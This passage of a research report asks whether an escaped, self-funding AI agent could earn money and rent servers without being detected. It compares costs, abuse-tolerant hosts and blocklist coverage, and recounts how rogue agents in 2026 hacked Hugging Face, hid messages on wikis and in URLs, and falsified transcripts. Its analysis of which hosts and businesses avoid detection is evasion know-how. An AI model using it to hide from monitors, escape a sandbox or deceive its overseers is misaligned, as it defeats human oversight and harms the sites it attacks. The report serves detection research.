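Other projects more closely resemble the agent in question, but fewer results are available for them. Automaton, launched in February 2026, must pay for its own servers and computing from a cryptocurrency wallet, and it may use profits to fund copies of itself. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes the design but gives no income figures. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an AI-run company with an explicit rule against spam. The company had earned nothing by its second day, which is far too early to judge, but according to its log, a similar business still had no revenue after about 200 days.

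The best result for a method without abusive traffic is second-hand. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through a platform. That many posts may annoy readers, but uploading them creates only ordinary web traffic.

In most of these experiments, people also supplied the bank account or the starting money, and often both. An escaped agent would have to get past identity checks by itself or find services without them.

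### A monthly budget

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could write 5 million tokens a day for about $75. That is $15 per million tokens, or $2,250 for 30 days.

The estimate leaves out the cost of what the agent reads. At each step, an agent typically resends the model its instructions and much of its earlier work, and the provider charges for that text too. The agents in the seven-model test read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million, a ratio of about 38 to 1. At $15 per million, the tokens they wrote would have cost $108, but etailment puts the actual bill at $2,833.35. The comparison is rough because the models' prices differed, but a budget based only on output misses most of the cost.

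Actual bills are therefore a better guide. The seven-model test cost about $135 per agent per day, even though almost every agent was idle most of the time. In the earlier 24-hour test, the startup lost $447, of which $347.50 did not come out of the agent's accounts and was presumably model fees. Server rent is minor by comparison, at $5 to $10 a month for a small server (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). A careless agent might spend far more, since the one Cross describes rented five very large machines for a job that a small server could have done.

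Air and colleagues give cloud prices for an agent that runs its own model. The smaller Qwen models need one A100 graphics processor, at $1 to $2 an hour, and the larger one runs on two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

| Arrangement | Model fees for 30 days | Server rent for 30 days | $200 jobs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens only, as Bollinger and colleagues estimate | $2,250 | $5–10 | 12 |
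| Average agent in the seven-model test | About $4,050 | $5–10 | 21 |
| Agent in the 24-hour test, if it kept up that pace | About $10,400 | $5–10 | 53 |
| Own smaller model on one A100 | None | $720–1,440 | 4–8 |
| Own larger model on two H100s | None | $3,600–5,760 | 18–29 |

The last column uses the median price in the Remote Labor Index and ignores marketplace fees, outside tools and unpaid work. Luna's AI bill of roughly $4,000 a month is close to the second row.

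On these figures, no agent that paid a provider for a leading model has been shown to cover its costs. At the 2.5% success rate, an agent that cost $135 a day would have to attempt between 9 and 27 freelance projects daily to break even. The blog would bring in about $860 over 30 days if its income lasted, enough to pay for an A100 at the lower price but not the higher one. None of the earnings tests shows what a model small enough to run on an A100 could earn.

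The gap could close, because agents can reduce the costs behind it. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent developed an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store, at a cost of about $1,000. Partway through, the agent reorganised its work unprompted and cut its running costs to a tenth. The same saving would reduce the $4,050 in the table to about $405, which three median-priced jobs a month would cover. Qu and colleagues mention a hosted model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $720 a month. With costs that low, a modest programming business could plausibly break even, especially with better models than those tested in 2025.

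### Which businesses are quiet

| Source of money or computing | Traffic it requires | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance work through a marketplace | Ordinary web traffic | 2.5% of projects acceptable in 2025; no live earnings test |
| Articles on a publishing platform | Ordinary web traffic | One report of about $200 in a week |
| Trading in shares or cryptocurrency | Ordinary requests to an exchange | Studied several times; Qu and colleagues give no income |
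| An app or online service of its own | Ordinary traffic, until it needs customers | No new revenue in either Bottleneck Labs test |
| Sales by unsolicited email or invoice | Bulk messages, usually from another company's servers | No revenue, many complaints |
| Rewards for reporting security flaws | Probes of other people's systems, which can resemble attacks | Only a hypothetical example in Bollinger and colleagues |
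| Stolen computing power | Scans and break-ins | 81% success against easy targets |

The businesses in the first three rows generate little abusive traffic because the platforms they use already have customers. A marketplace has clients, a publishing platform has readers and an exchange has people to trade with. An agent that sells its own product has to find customers itself, and unsolicited email is the cheapest way to do it. But the platforms that supply customers also try to keep bots out, an obstacle that the agent with the iPhone app encountered.

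A quiet agent that doesn't earn enough has to stop when its money runs out, while one that turns to fraud may last longer. The agents still running after a year would therefore be a biased sample of those that started. They would include the few with a workable honest business, and probably more that engage in misconduct a blocklist wouldn't detect, such as charging clients for poor work under a false name.

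Growth makes it harder for an agent to avoid abusive traffic. It can pay for new copies from its profits without producing any, but this takes time. If it costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,200, it needs five months to save one month's costs for a second copy. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to install a copy on a hacked machine, and paid no rent. An agent that tried to spread quickly would therefore have a strong reason to hack machines, and would then show up in the scanning and malware data that blocklists already use. Copies that all sold the same service would also compete with each other, so one agent's income is a poor guide to what each of a hundred copies would earn.

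A larger group also has more chances to make a mistake. If each copy had a 1% chance per month of doing something that got its address listed, a single agent would probably avoid being listed for years, but a group of 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one listing in a given month, assuming the copies' mistakes were independent. Copies of the same model would probably tend to make the same mistakes, so listings might come in clusters, which would give an investigator several listed addresses to compare. A single listing would not expose the other 99 copies unless somebody worked out what the machines had in common.

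## What records from abuse-tolerant hosting companies show

An agent that earns money quietly still has to rent a server. Under Spamhaus' rules, its choice of host affects its risk of an accusatory listing more than its conduct there does. Researchers can't easily measure how much more from outside, because they usually find abusive hosts through customers who visibly misbehave. A hosting company's own records also include the customers nobody complained about, so when police seize those records or a hacker leaks them, researchers can compare the whole customer base with what outsiders had noticed.

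No known AI agent appears in any of these records, and the two most detailed sets end in 2018 and 2020. The records show what happened to quiet human customers, who are the closest available substitute for low-noise agents.

### MaxiDed and its borrowed addresses

MaxiDed, a hosting company registered in Dominica, advertised which kinds of abuse it would allow on each server. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the seized databases, which cover more than seven years of orders, payments, server addresses and support requests. The researchers had good reason to trust the records because they agreed with a police wiretap and with archived copies of the company's web shop.

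MaxiDed ran a marketplace on which 14 outside merchants offered servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies. It had no network of its own and resold these servers under its own name for a 20% fee. The researchers traced the servers to 394 upstream companies. Fifteen of them supplied half of the abuse-permitting servers that MaxiDed sold, and hundreds of others supplied the rest.

Of the 6,782 customers who bought a server, 66% bought at least one on which the host allowed abuse. The other 34% included both honest customers and people who misused the cheaper servers, in unknown proportions. For ethical reasons, the researchers compiled only aggregate figures about customers, so they did not examine quiet customers individually.

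Customers with permission for abuse were not necessarily noisy either. Noroozian and colleagues give lifespans for 9,425 abuse-permitting servers, grouped by the riskiest activity that the seller allowed. For 4,271 of them (45%), the seller allowed nothing riskier than file sharing, streaming, pirated software, pornography, chained VPN connections and seedboxes, which are servers for exchanging large files. None of these activities meets the main blocklists' published criteria for listing. However, some customers did more than their terms allowed, and MaxiDed's staff privately accepted botnet controllers that they would not advertise.

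The researchers then compared MaxiDed's addresses with six outside sources of abuse data. They report how many addresses appeared in each source, but not what share appeared in at least one. An address that appears in two sources is counted twice, so adding the counts gives an upper limit on the number that appeared in any of them.

| Year | MaxiDed addresses | Flagged by the source with the most hits | Upper limit for all sources with data that year |
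|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 985 | 85 (9%) | 128 (13%) |
| 2017 | 906 | 40 (4%) | 72 (8%) |
| 2018 (to May) | 145 | 20 (14%) | 20 (14%) |

So in every year, at least 86% of the addresses belonging to a notorious host's customers were not flagged by any of these sources. Noroozian and colleagues call the coverage of abuse disappointing.

The figure is not a miss rate for blocklists in general. Five of the six sources concentrate on phishing or on websites that spread malware, and the sixth is Spamhaus' list of domains. The comparison left out the SBL and the XBL, which might have caught some of the customers who scanned or spammed. Some of the unflagged addresses also belonged to people who had done nothing to deserve a flag. The comparison does show that a quiet MaxiDed customer would have been one of many that these six sources didn't flag.

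Domains were more likely than addresses to be blocklisted. In 2017 the Spamhaus domain list included 696 of the 3,573 registered domains on MaxiDed's servers, or 19%, but only 4% of the addresses were linked to a listed domain. If an agent sold something under its own domain name, the domain might therefore get a bad reputation while the server's address stayed clean.

The upstream companies responded to complaints by ending between 15% and 23% of the abuse-permitting leases early, depending on the risk group. They also ended 15.7% of the leases on servers sold without permission for abuse early, compared with 15.4% of those sold for scanning, so what a customer had paid for poorly predicted how much trouble the customer would cause.

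This kind of host would have been cheap for a quiet agent. The median price of a virtual server that permitted abuse was $35 a month, $10 more than for one that didn't, and MaxiDed accepted bitcoin. The extra $10 is small compared with the thousands of dollars an agent might spend on model fees. The agent would have received an address at an ordinary hosting company, and public records usually would not have linked that address to MaxiDed.

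### A host with its own network

The second set of records comes from a host that was easier to blocklist. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, does not name the company, but industry reports had ranked it among the worst hosts since the early 2010s. The company has its own data centre in the Netherlands and its own address ranges. Dutch fiscal investigators raided it in September 2020 and copied its records, and it is still in business.

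The copied records contain 1,309,540 abuse complaints spanning nine years. The researchers sorted them by subject and checked whether the company had passed each one on to the customer responsible. When they were unsure, they assumed that it had.

| Subject of complaint | Complaints | Share passed on to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% |
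| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% |
| Botnet controllers and attacks that flood a target with traffic | 9,480 | 11.1% |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% |
| Port scans and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,309,540 | 2.6% |

The company's response to a complaint depended at least as much on who sent it as on what it was about. It passed on 60% of Spamhaus' reports about spam, 83% of those about scanning and comment spam, and 84% of those about botnet controllers. It responded to 72% of the phishing reports from Netcraft, an anti-phishing firm. But it rarely acted on the 57,562 automatic complaints from Fail2Ban, a program that reports failed login attempts. It also mostly ignored complaints from individuals, who would have included any client cheated by a rogue agent.

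Spamhaus had this influence because it could hurt the company's whole business. In a message to one customer on 25 December 2011, the company admitted that it hadn't cared when Spamhaus listed that customer's addresses. Spamhaus then listed a few blocks of 512 addresses, and finally every address the company had. The company complained that thousands of people could no longer send email because of this one customer.

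This is about the clearest documented case of a listing by association. Every quiet customer on the network was on the list that day. The harm seems to have been mainly to email, as expected from the SBL. When customers asked for addresses outside the listed ranges, the company offered to relay their mail through addresses that Spamhaus had not listed. An agent that sent no email might not have noticed. An entry on DROP, the firewall list, would have been more disruptive, and Bijmans and colleagues report that the company was on DROP in 2025. An agent that rented a server there would get an accusatory listing on its first day.

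Such an entry covers many quiet customers. The researchers connected complaints to 3,114 of 16,030 registered customers, so about four in five had no complaint linked to them. That share probably overstates how many were quiet, because some people register and never rent anything, the researchers couldn't link 14% of the complaints to a customer, and somebody had probably deleted complaints from the last two years. A lack of complaints doesn't prove good conduct either. Still, complaints were concentrated on a few customers, one of whom drew 29,623 about port scans within two years, so a listing of the whole network must have included many people who had nothing to do with the abuse.

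The records also make it seem less likely that a notice from Spamhaus would lead a host to discover an agent. This company usually forwarded complaints to the customer and asked for a fix, which would have warned an agent without revealing it to the company. Fewer than five employees dealt with customers. The researchers found only four terminations for abuse in nine years, all for flooding targets with traffic, which could damage the company's own network. One reseller stayed a customer despite more than 18,000 complaints. A conscientious host might well look more closely, but an agent worried about inspection would choose a host like this one.

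Bijmans and colleagues are very reluctant to generalise from a single company. They also dispute calling it "bulletproof", because it did the minimum needed to protect its business and showed no clear intention to enable abuse from the outset. That distinction made little difference to a customer once the whole network was on the list.

### Customers of Virtualine and Media Land

More recent seizures and leaks suggest that many criminals who pay for this hosting are quiet in the same sense as a low-noise agent. In October 2026 the FBI seized the main domain of Virtualine, a host that sought customers on hacker forums. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) quotes a 2024 forum post in which the company said it allowed phishing, card fraud, spam and port scanning. Virtualine disputes the authorities' allegations.

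CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) reports the blockchain-analysis company TRM's breakdown of Virtualine's income. Ransomware groups accounted for 4.8%, malware infrastructure for 2% and other services for cybercriminals for 3.2%, a total of 10%. Sextortion schemes accounted for 16.6%, and cryptocurrency mixers, which obscure where a payment came from, for 12.8%. The largest single customer was a drug marketplace.

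A drug marketplace or a mixer can operate as a website without scanning anyone or sending spam, so a spam trap or honeypot would have nothing to record. Such tenants may have brought Virtualine more income than the ransomware groups that made it notorious, based on TRM's figures. Income is a rough proxy for the number of customers, though, because one rich marketplace can bring in more than hundreds of small-time phishers.

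Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* reports that the Dutch police also seized dozens of Virtualine's physical servers, which took hundreds of virtual ones offline, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers. An agent on one of those servers would have lost its machine, and the police might now hold its payment history and possibly its files. The police could find a quiet agent this way without relying on its traffic, but they would have to recognise what they had found, and they describe the customers simply as criminals.

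An unknown hacker stole data from Media Land, a Russian hosting company, in early 2025. *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that the leaked files show who past customers were, what they bought and what they hosted. HEAL Security's *Inside the Leaks that Exposed the Hidden Infrastructure Behind a Ransomware Operation* adds that the database includes server configurations and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Someone with records like these could repeat the MaxiDed comparison against current blocklists, including the SBL and the XBL, and count the customers who never appeared on any of them.

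HEAL Security describes an investigation with a different purpose, in which analysts at the security firm Analyst1 combined the database with leaked messages from the ransomware group BlackBasta. The group ran about 200 servers at Media Land and used 17 to 20 gigabits per second of bandwidth. The United States, Britain and Australia later sanctioned Media Land, which they accused of serving several ransomware groups, The Record reported.

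### How outsiders recognise an abusive network

The oldest method is to count abuse reports. Researchers gather them from many sources, assign each to an autonomous system, and look for networks with an unusually high concentration. Interisle's ranking of hosting networks is a recent example. The method works best on small networks, because twenty abusive addresses are 8% of a network of 256 but only 0.002% of a cloud company's million.

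Noroozian and colleagues describe how abusive hosts stopped relying on their own networks and rented servers from legitimate companies, whose ordinary traffic diluted the abuse. Researchers responded by looking for concentrations of abuse in the smaller blocks of addresses that a company had sublet, as recorded in WHOIS, the public register of who holds which addresses. This works only if the company keeps its entries up to date and the abusive host is a formal reseller. To test both assumptions, Noroozian and colleagues sampled ten servers used by the abusive host MaxiDed at each of 22 reputable upstream companies. WHOIS showed a sublet block in 24% of cases, and none of the entries named MaxiDed.

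Counting abuse can't find a host whose customers are all quiet, however precisely someone draws the boundaries. Other methods rely less on customers' behaviour.

Investigators can sometimes find a new abusive network by following the companies behind a known one. On 11 February 2026, the threat-intelligence firm Silent Push noticed infrastructure moving from Railnet, a host with a bad reputation, to a newly registered network called Omegatech, where it also found Virtualine, according to Help Net Security. Such moves can be hard to trace. Spamhaus describes modern abusive hosts that split their business among shell companies and get data-centre space and addresses separately, through resellers and brokers. A new company that rents addresses from a broker isn't suspicious in itself. Silent Push could trace the move to Omegatech because it already knew about Railnet.

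Links to upstream networks can help in a similar way. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, identified the German provider aurologic as a carrier for many high-risk hosts, including Virtualine, Railnet and the sanctioned Aeza Group. A host that bought its connection from the same carrier might attract attention before any of its customers misbehaved. This would be weak evidence, because a carrier can also have honest customers.

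A third approach is to measure how often a network's address ranges change, because a host whose ranges keep getting listed has a reason to replace them. Bijmans and colleagues compared the Dutch host with three other disreputable hosts and three reputable ones. The disreputable hosts added and withdrew large parts of their address space every year, while the reputable ones withdrew few addresses. Several other supposed warning signs did not separate the groups. At the Dutch host, 43% of address announcements lasted less than half a year, compared with 47%, 51% and 81% at the reputable hosts. Most of the hosts in both groups also divided their space into small blocks.

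Seven companies are too few to establish a general pattern. Even if the pattern holds, it comes from hosts trying to escape blocklist listings. A host with only quiet customers would have few listings to escape, so its address ranges would probably stay as stable as a reputable company's.

The security company Sophos noticed that attackers in several unrelated cases had used Windows servers with identical names, according to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting providers renting cheap infrastructure to supply virtual machines*. The names matched because the servers came from templates in VMmanager, a legitimate program for managing virtual machines that doesn't give each copy a new name. Sophos found tens of thousands of such machines exposed to the internet and tied most of the malicious infrastructure to particular hosts, including Stark Industries Solutions, which had been under sanctions.

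A template match could include a quiet agent's server, because the name comes from the template, not the agent's activity. But VMmanager is popular with hosting companies, so a search would also return many harmless machines. An investigator would still need a reason to prefer one match to another.

| Sign of an abusive network | Would it pick out a host with only quiet customers? |
|---|---|
| High concentration of reported abuse | No |
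| Abuse concentrated in a sublet block | No |
| Frequent replacement of address ranges | Probably not, since there are few listings to escape |
| Company records or infrastructure that lead back to a known abusive host | Yes, if such a link exists and somebody finds it |
| A carrier that serves many abusive hosts | Possibly, as weak evidence |
| Server templates shared with a known abusive host | Possibly, along with many innocent hosts |

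All the signs that could work depend on a link to a host that already has a bad reputation. A new company with an ordinary carrier, its own server images and stable addresses would show none of these signs, even if all its customers were rogue agents.

It is not obvious that anyone would start such a company. Abusive hosts mainly sell tolerance of complaints, which a quiet agent has little use for, and the business doesn't seem very profitable. Noroozian and colleagues estimated that MaxiDed made about $280,000 in profit over seven years, before wages and office costs. An ordinary host that accepted cryptocurrency and didn't check names would suit the agent just as well. It would also be harder to identify from the outside, because most of its customers would be honest.

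### What an address inherits

Short leases make it more likely that an address still carries a previous tenant's blocklist listing. At MaxiDed, the median lease was 46 days on servers that allowed scanning and 31 days on those that allowed forged source addresses. When a lease ended, the upstream company could assign the address to a quiet agent.

The surrounding network's record can also hurt or protect a server. At the Dutch host, one customer's spam eventually put everyone on the SBL. Noroozian and colleagues point out that abuse on addresses from MaxiDed's upstream companies counted against a large legitimate company, whose non-abusive traffic usually diluted it below the level that would raise suspicion. A blocklist operator could still list the individual server, but an agent that sends no abusive traffic avoids that risk too, while benefiting fully from the network's reputation.

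Several customers sometimes share one address. Cheap web hosting often places many sites on one machine, and a mail relay sends everybody's messages from its own address. Even the narrowest blocklist entry, a single address, then affects customers who did nothing wrong. Sharing can also protect a customer. When the Dutch host relayed mail for customers in listed ranges, receiving servers would have checked the relay's address instead of the customers' own.

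Inherited listings provide very little information about any particular customer. Suppose one of Virtualine's roughly 3,000 customers was a rogue agent and a blocklist included the whole network. The agent would be listed, but an investigator who picked a customer at random would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding it. If customers attracted complaints at the rate in the Dutch host's records, removing those with complaints would still leave about 2,400 candidates. The investigator would need the host's own data to narrow them down further.

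### Where an agent might rent

The kind of host determines most of what an agent inherits.

| Place to rent | Whose reputation the address carries | Likely result for a quiet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-tolerant host with its own network | The host's | An accusatory listing with everyone else, once the host is notorious |
| Abuse-tolerant reseller such as MaxiDed | The legitimate upstream company's | Usually no accusatory listing |
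| Large cloud company | The cloud company's, plus any trace of the last tenant | Perhaps a PBL entry; DROP leaves out legitimate networks |
| Ordinary reseller | The upstream company's or the reseller's, depending on who holds the range | Usually no accusatory listing, unless the reseller neglects complaints |
| Marketplace for computing power | That of whoever owns the machine | Varies from machine to machine; perhaps a PBL entry if it is in a home |

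The last row is an inference from how such marketplaces work, since none of the seized records comes from one. A marketplace lets owners of spare machines rent them to strangers, so an agent's jobs might run in a data centre one day and on a household connection the next. No single address would build up much history of the agent's activity.

Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* distinguishes abuse-tolerant hosts that have their own data centre from those that take short leases and those that rent out stolen or hacked machines. A customer renting a stolen or hacked machine may believe it is an ordinary server. But the break-in could put the machine's address on the XBL, and the rightful owner could switch the machine off at any time.

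A notorious host is therefore a bad choice for a quiet agent, unless the agent needs the anonymity that Virtualine promised its customers. An agent with a stolen identity or a human accomplice could open an account directly with a large cloud company. The agents most likely to be covered by a whole-network listing are those that can't pass an identity check elsewhere or that choose their host carelessly.

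## How escaped AI agents and covert remote workers were noticed

Rogue agents can be discovered without a blocklist entry. In 2026, several groups of AI agents acted on the internet in ways their developer had not authorised, and people eventually noticed. As far as anyone knows, none of these agents rented its own server or paid its own bills, and most were noisy, so they are an imperfect guide to a low-noise agent. But they show which signals have exposed real agents and how long people took to understand those signals. North Korean remote workers, who earn wages under false names and send mostly ordinary traffic, are human but behave more like a low-noise agent.

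### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet, and installed software through an internal package server called Artifactory. Some agents had impossible exercises and looked for a way to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the package server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked.

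Accounts of the attack give different dates because they start from different events. OpenAI's August technical report puts the agents' first contact with a public website on 8 July. Early on 11 July they obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted by the link blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. It begins on 9 July because it draws on the agents' logs from a code sandbox. The last action dates from the afternoon of 13 July, and the blogger Dubach writes that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day. The agents were therefore inside the company's systems for about two and a half days.

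Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the company discovered the break-in through several signals that fitted together in its security data, where it uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise. The company says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Because 11 July was a Saturday, the first warnings may not have been read immediately.

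The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, taking many thousands of actions across a large number of short-lived sandboxes. But it couldn't tell whose system it was, or whether it used a commercial model or one that anybody can download.

Neither company reported that address reputation contributed to the discovery, and it probably would have been little use. The agents used login tokens that real Hugging Face users had exposed in public, so the accounts had legitimate histories. They also didn't need a command server of the kind on Spamhaus' Botnet Controller List, because the hijacked machines collected their instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and left the results there. A blocklist operator would have had to list Hugging Face to interrupt that exchange.

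### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI had more information than its victim but took longer to work out what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's report gives the details. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, they investigated a package server that had failed under the agents' activity and found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

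The alert that finally led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Agents had begun to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a monitoring tool picked up unusual requests related to identities and permissions. Responders then found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that agents had left in an account at another company. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it was already investigating the same incident. It had replaced two of the credentials and come across both the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

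Without the later break-in, the server's name might still have led Hugging Face to OpenAI. Nobody else could have made the match, because the evidence was in the two companies' private records. Spamhaus also exchanges data with other networks, so a blocklist operator could in principle learn of such a discovery. But the useful clues in this case were credentials, an account and a server name, which a list of IP addresses doesn't include.

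OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim deserves some caution because OpenAI is judging what its own system would have done. OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning because it ran the models. A company that only rents a server to an agent can't do this if the model runs at an inference provider.

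Records of what an agent did can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were always small in scale and were aimed at the automatic scorer, not a security team, but an investigator would have had to read the same transcripts.

### A wiki full of apparent spam

Another group of OpenAI's agents posted most of its messages publicly, but outsiders still took about three months to recognise them. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, describes how the agents used DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers. The site had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

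The agents had to answer timed series of questions by looking things up on the web. OpenAI allowed them to read websites but not to post. They found a way to write on the wiki anyway and shared answers there. They made their first successful edit on 24 May, and in the week from 16 June they made around 13,000. The researchers think these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

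A moderator was the first to notice, and began clearing away what looked like spam on 2 June, according to the software developer Willison. At the busiest time, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the administrator deleted about 100, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time.

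A person noticed the abuse within days but apparently took it for an ordinary nuisance. A report to a blocklist operator might have gotten the addresses listed for website spam, but it would not have shown that AI was involved. The addresses also belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which has many legitimate customers.

OpenAI may have noticed next. From 21 June, 13 addresses registered to the company visited the wiki in a pattern that looked human, and 42 others behaved similarly. The agents stopped a day later, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and her colleagues infer that OpenAI's staff found the message board and probably intervened. The public first heard about the incident ten weeks later. Reuters reports that the researchers discovered the wiki in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s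 AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

Addresses did help the researchers work out whose agents these were. Of about 17,000 edits on DSEWiki, 98.5% came from Azure. That is weak evidence by itself, since an outside customer could also have used Azure to run agents on OpenAI's models. But within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from an address that OpenAI publicly lists for its page-fetching tool. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from that tool in June alone. The visits from OpenAI's offices and the names the agents gave themselves, such as "OpenAIResearcher", were further evidence.

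This kind of attribution depends on who owns an address, not on its reputation. It would be much less useful against a rogue agent on a rented server. Nobody publishes a list of addresses that belong to escaped agents, and an agent with a false identity would be unlikely to put its developer's name in its username.

### From one wiki to many sites

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who soon found other sites after the first wiki became public, and kept discovering more. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, published on 9 September, five days after the original story, compared the findings of six groups of investigators. Their counts differed, but all those that Reuters spoke to put the number above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously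 undisclosed sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, though she said, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Many of these sites were obscure, such as a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. The owners didn't answer Reuters' messages, so it is unclear whether any of them had noticed the agents.

The investigators mostly compared content. They looked for text from the German wiki on other sites, for similar usernames, and for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. They could trace the activity to IP addresses in only some cases, and those addresses again pointed to Azure.

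Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* extended the search to four services that don't store what users send them. The agents had put about 1,000 messages into the text of web links, so there was no page for a moderator to see or delete. Zenity found the messages because search engines that index links between websites had recorded them between 10 May and 20 July.

Zenity's attribution is less certain than the one for the wiki. None of the names matched those in the original report, and about a third of the messages were about subjects the report had not mentioned. A few dozen were bare tests that could not be connected to anyone. Zenity attributes most of the rest to the same agents because they had similar tasks, destinations and naming habits.

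These searches resemble the way Spamhaus used the common features of known scam domains at KDDI to find new ones. The searches worked well because thousands of agents were doing closely related tasks, and many had received identical questions. A single agent that did varied jobs for paying clients would leave less to match, and most of what it wrote would be in private messages or the clients' files.

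Zenity also suggests that some websites may have limited or blocked requests from the agents' cloud addresses because so much automated traffic comes from the cloud. When the agents sent requests through other public services, the destination saw those services' addresses instead. If Zenity is right, the poor reputation of cloud addresses did hinder the agents, but their workaround hid the addresses that could have identified them. OpenAI's sandbox also prevented the agents from reaching some sites directly, which gave them another reason to use these services, so their motive remains a guess.

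### Heavy traffic on a busy site

The agents were noticeable on DSEWiki partly because almost nobody else was active there. Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) covers much busier sites. The foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, investigated its own sites after several organisations disclosed incidents with AI agents.

The Wikimedia Foundation believes that OpenAI's agents made millions of automated requests for data, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata, its structured database. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. The agents also made test edits in parts of the wikis that ordinary readers don't see. The foundation considers the few changes they made to a citation tool potentially malicious. They also tried and failed to break into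 a public note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate.

Although the outage was obvious, the foundation did not publish its findings until 5 October, more than four months later, and it stressed how much effort the investigation and attribution had taken. On a site with so many readers and bots, even millions of requests were not enough to identify their source. A low-noise agent might look up a few hundred Wikipedia pages a day for its work, which would not cause an outage that prompted an investigation.

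The break-in attempts come closest to meeting Spamhaus' criteria. A site owner who reported them might get the source address listed. But the agents did far more reading and downloading, which matches none of the published triggers.

### An agent that walked into a honeypot

The kind of sensor that blocklists rely on caught an agent directly in only one case, when the criminals' agent contacted Symantec's honeypot, which the firm calls Skynet. The agent tried to use the honeypot as a model, and so sent it a full set of instructions.

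TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec as saying the agent's design seemed "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". Skynet's victims paid for its computing power and tokens. This theft brought it closer to supporting itself than any of OpenAI's agents, but it needed a steady supply of new victims, and searching for them led it to a honeypot.

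Even with the complete instructions, Symantec's data would not yield a list of only Skynet's addresses. Symantec did not say how many attackers or groups were behind the tens of thousands of addresses that contacted the decoy. Many of the requests came from people or programs looking for exposed AI services or testing stolen access keys. A blocklist operator could reasonably list addresses like these for abuse, but couldn't label each one as an AI agent's.

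Skynet's prompt included instructions to treat credential theft as routine programming work and to ignore safety warnings. Any inference provider that examined such a prompt would have strong evidence of abuse without looking at network traffic. A quiet agent's prompts might contain only a client's programming job, unless they also mentioned its false identity or its efforts to avoid shutdown.

### How long recognition took

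Detection delays range from days to months and depend on the observer, since a moderator, a developer and an outside researcher might each notice the same agents at different times.

| Agents | Who noticed | Signal | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Related signals in its security data | At most two and a half days after they entered its servers |
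| The same agents | OpenAI | Credentials that Hugging Face had also found | 12 days after they reached the internet on 8 July |
| OpenAI's agents on DSEWiki | A moderator | Unwanted pages that looked like spam | 9 days after the first successful edit |
| The same agents | OpenAI, as the researchers infer | Unknown | 28 days |
| The same agents | Von Arx and colleagues | A deliberate search for rogue agents | Three months |
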